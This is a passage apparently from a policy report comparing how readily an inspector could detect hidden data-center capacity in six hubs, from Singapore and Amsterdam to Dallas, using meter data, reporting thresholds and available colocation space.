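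Among the six hubs, Singapore offers a domestic inspector the most advantages. It has only about 70 data centers, one company reads the meters, and the government decides who may add capacity. The hub also covers the whole country, so there is no large rural area to search afterward. A new tenant would take nearly a fifth of the little space available. The main weakness is that the government holds almost all of these records, so a foreign inspector would have little to check them against.

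Such an inspector might do better in Amsterdam, where the hub is smaller and the energy reports are more open, although many Dutch data centers have not filed any. Frankfurt has a lower reporting threshold and better compliance, but also twice as much colocation space.

Detection is harder in the American hubs. Phoenix has little available space and only two main utilities, but no confirmed statewide reporting rule. Space is scarcest of all in Northern Virginia, but tenants there already hold enough for nearly 1,500 test sites. Detection is probably hardest in Dallas, because more space is available, the apparent reporting threshold is 75 MW, and new projects are spreading beyond the usual 30-mile radius.
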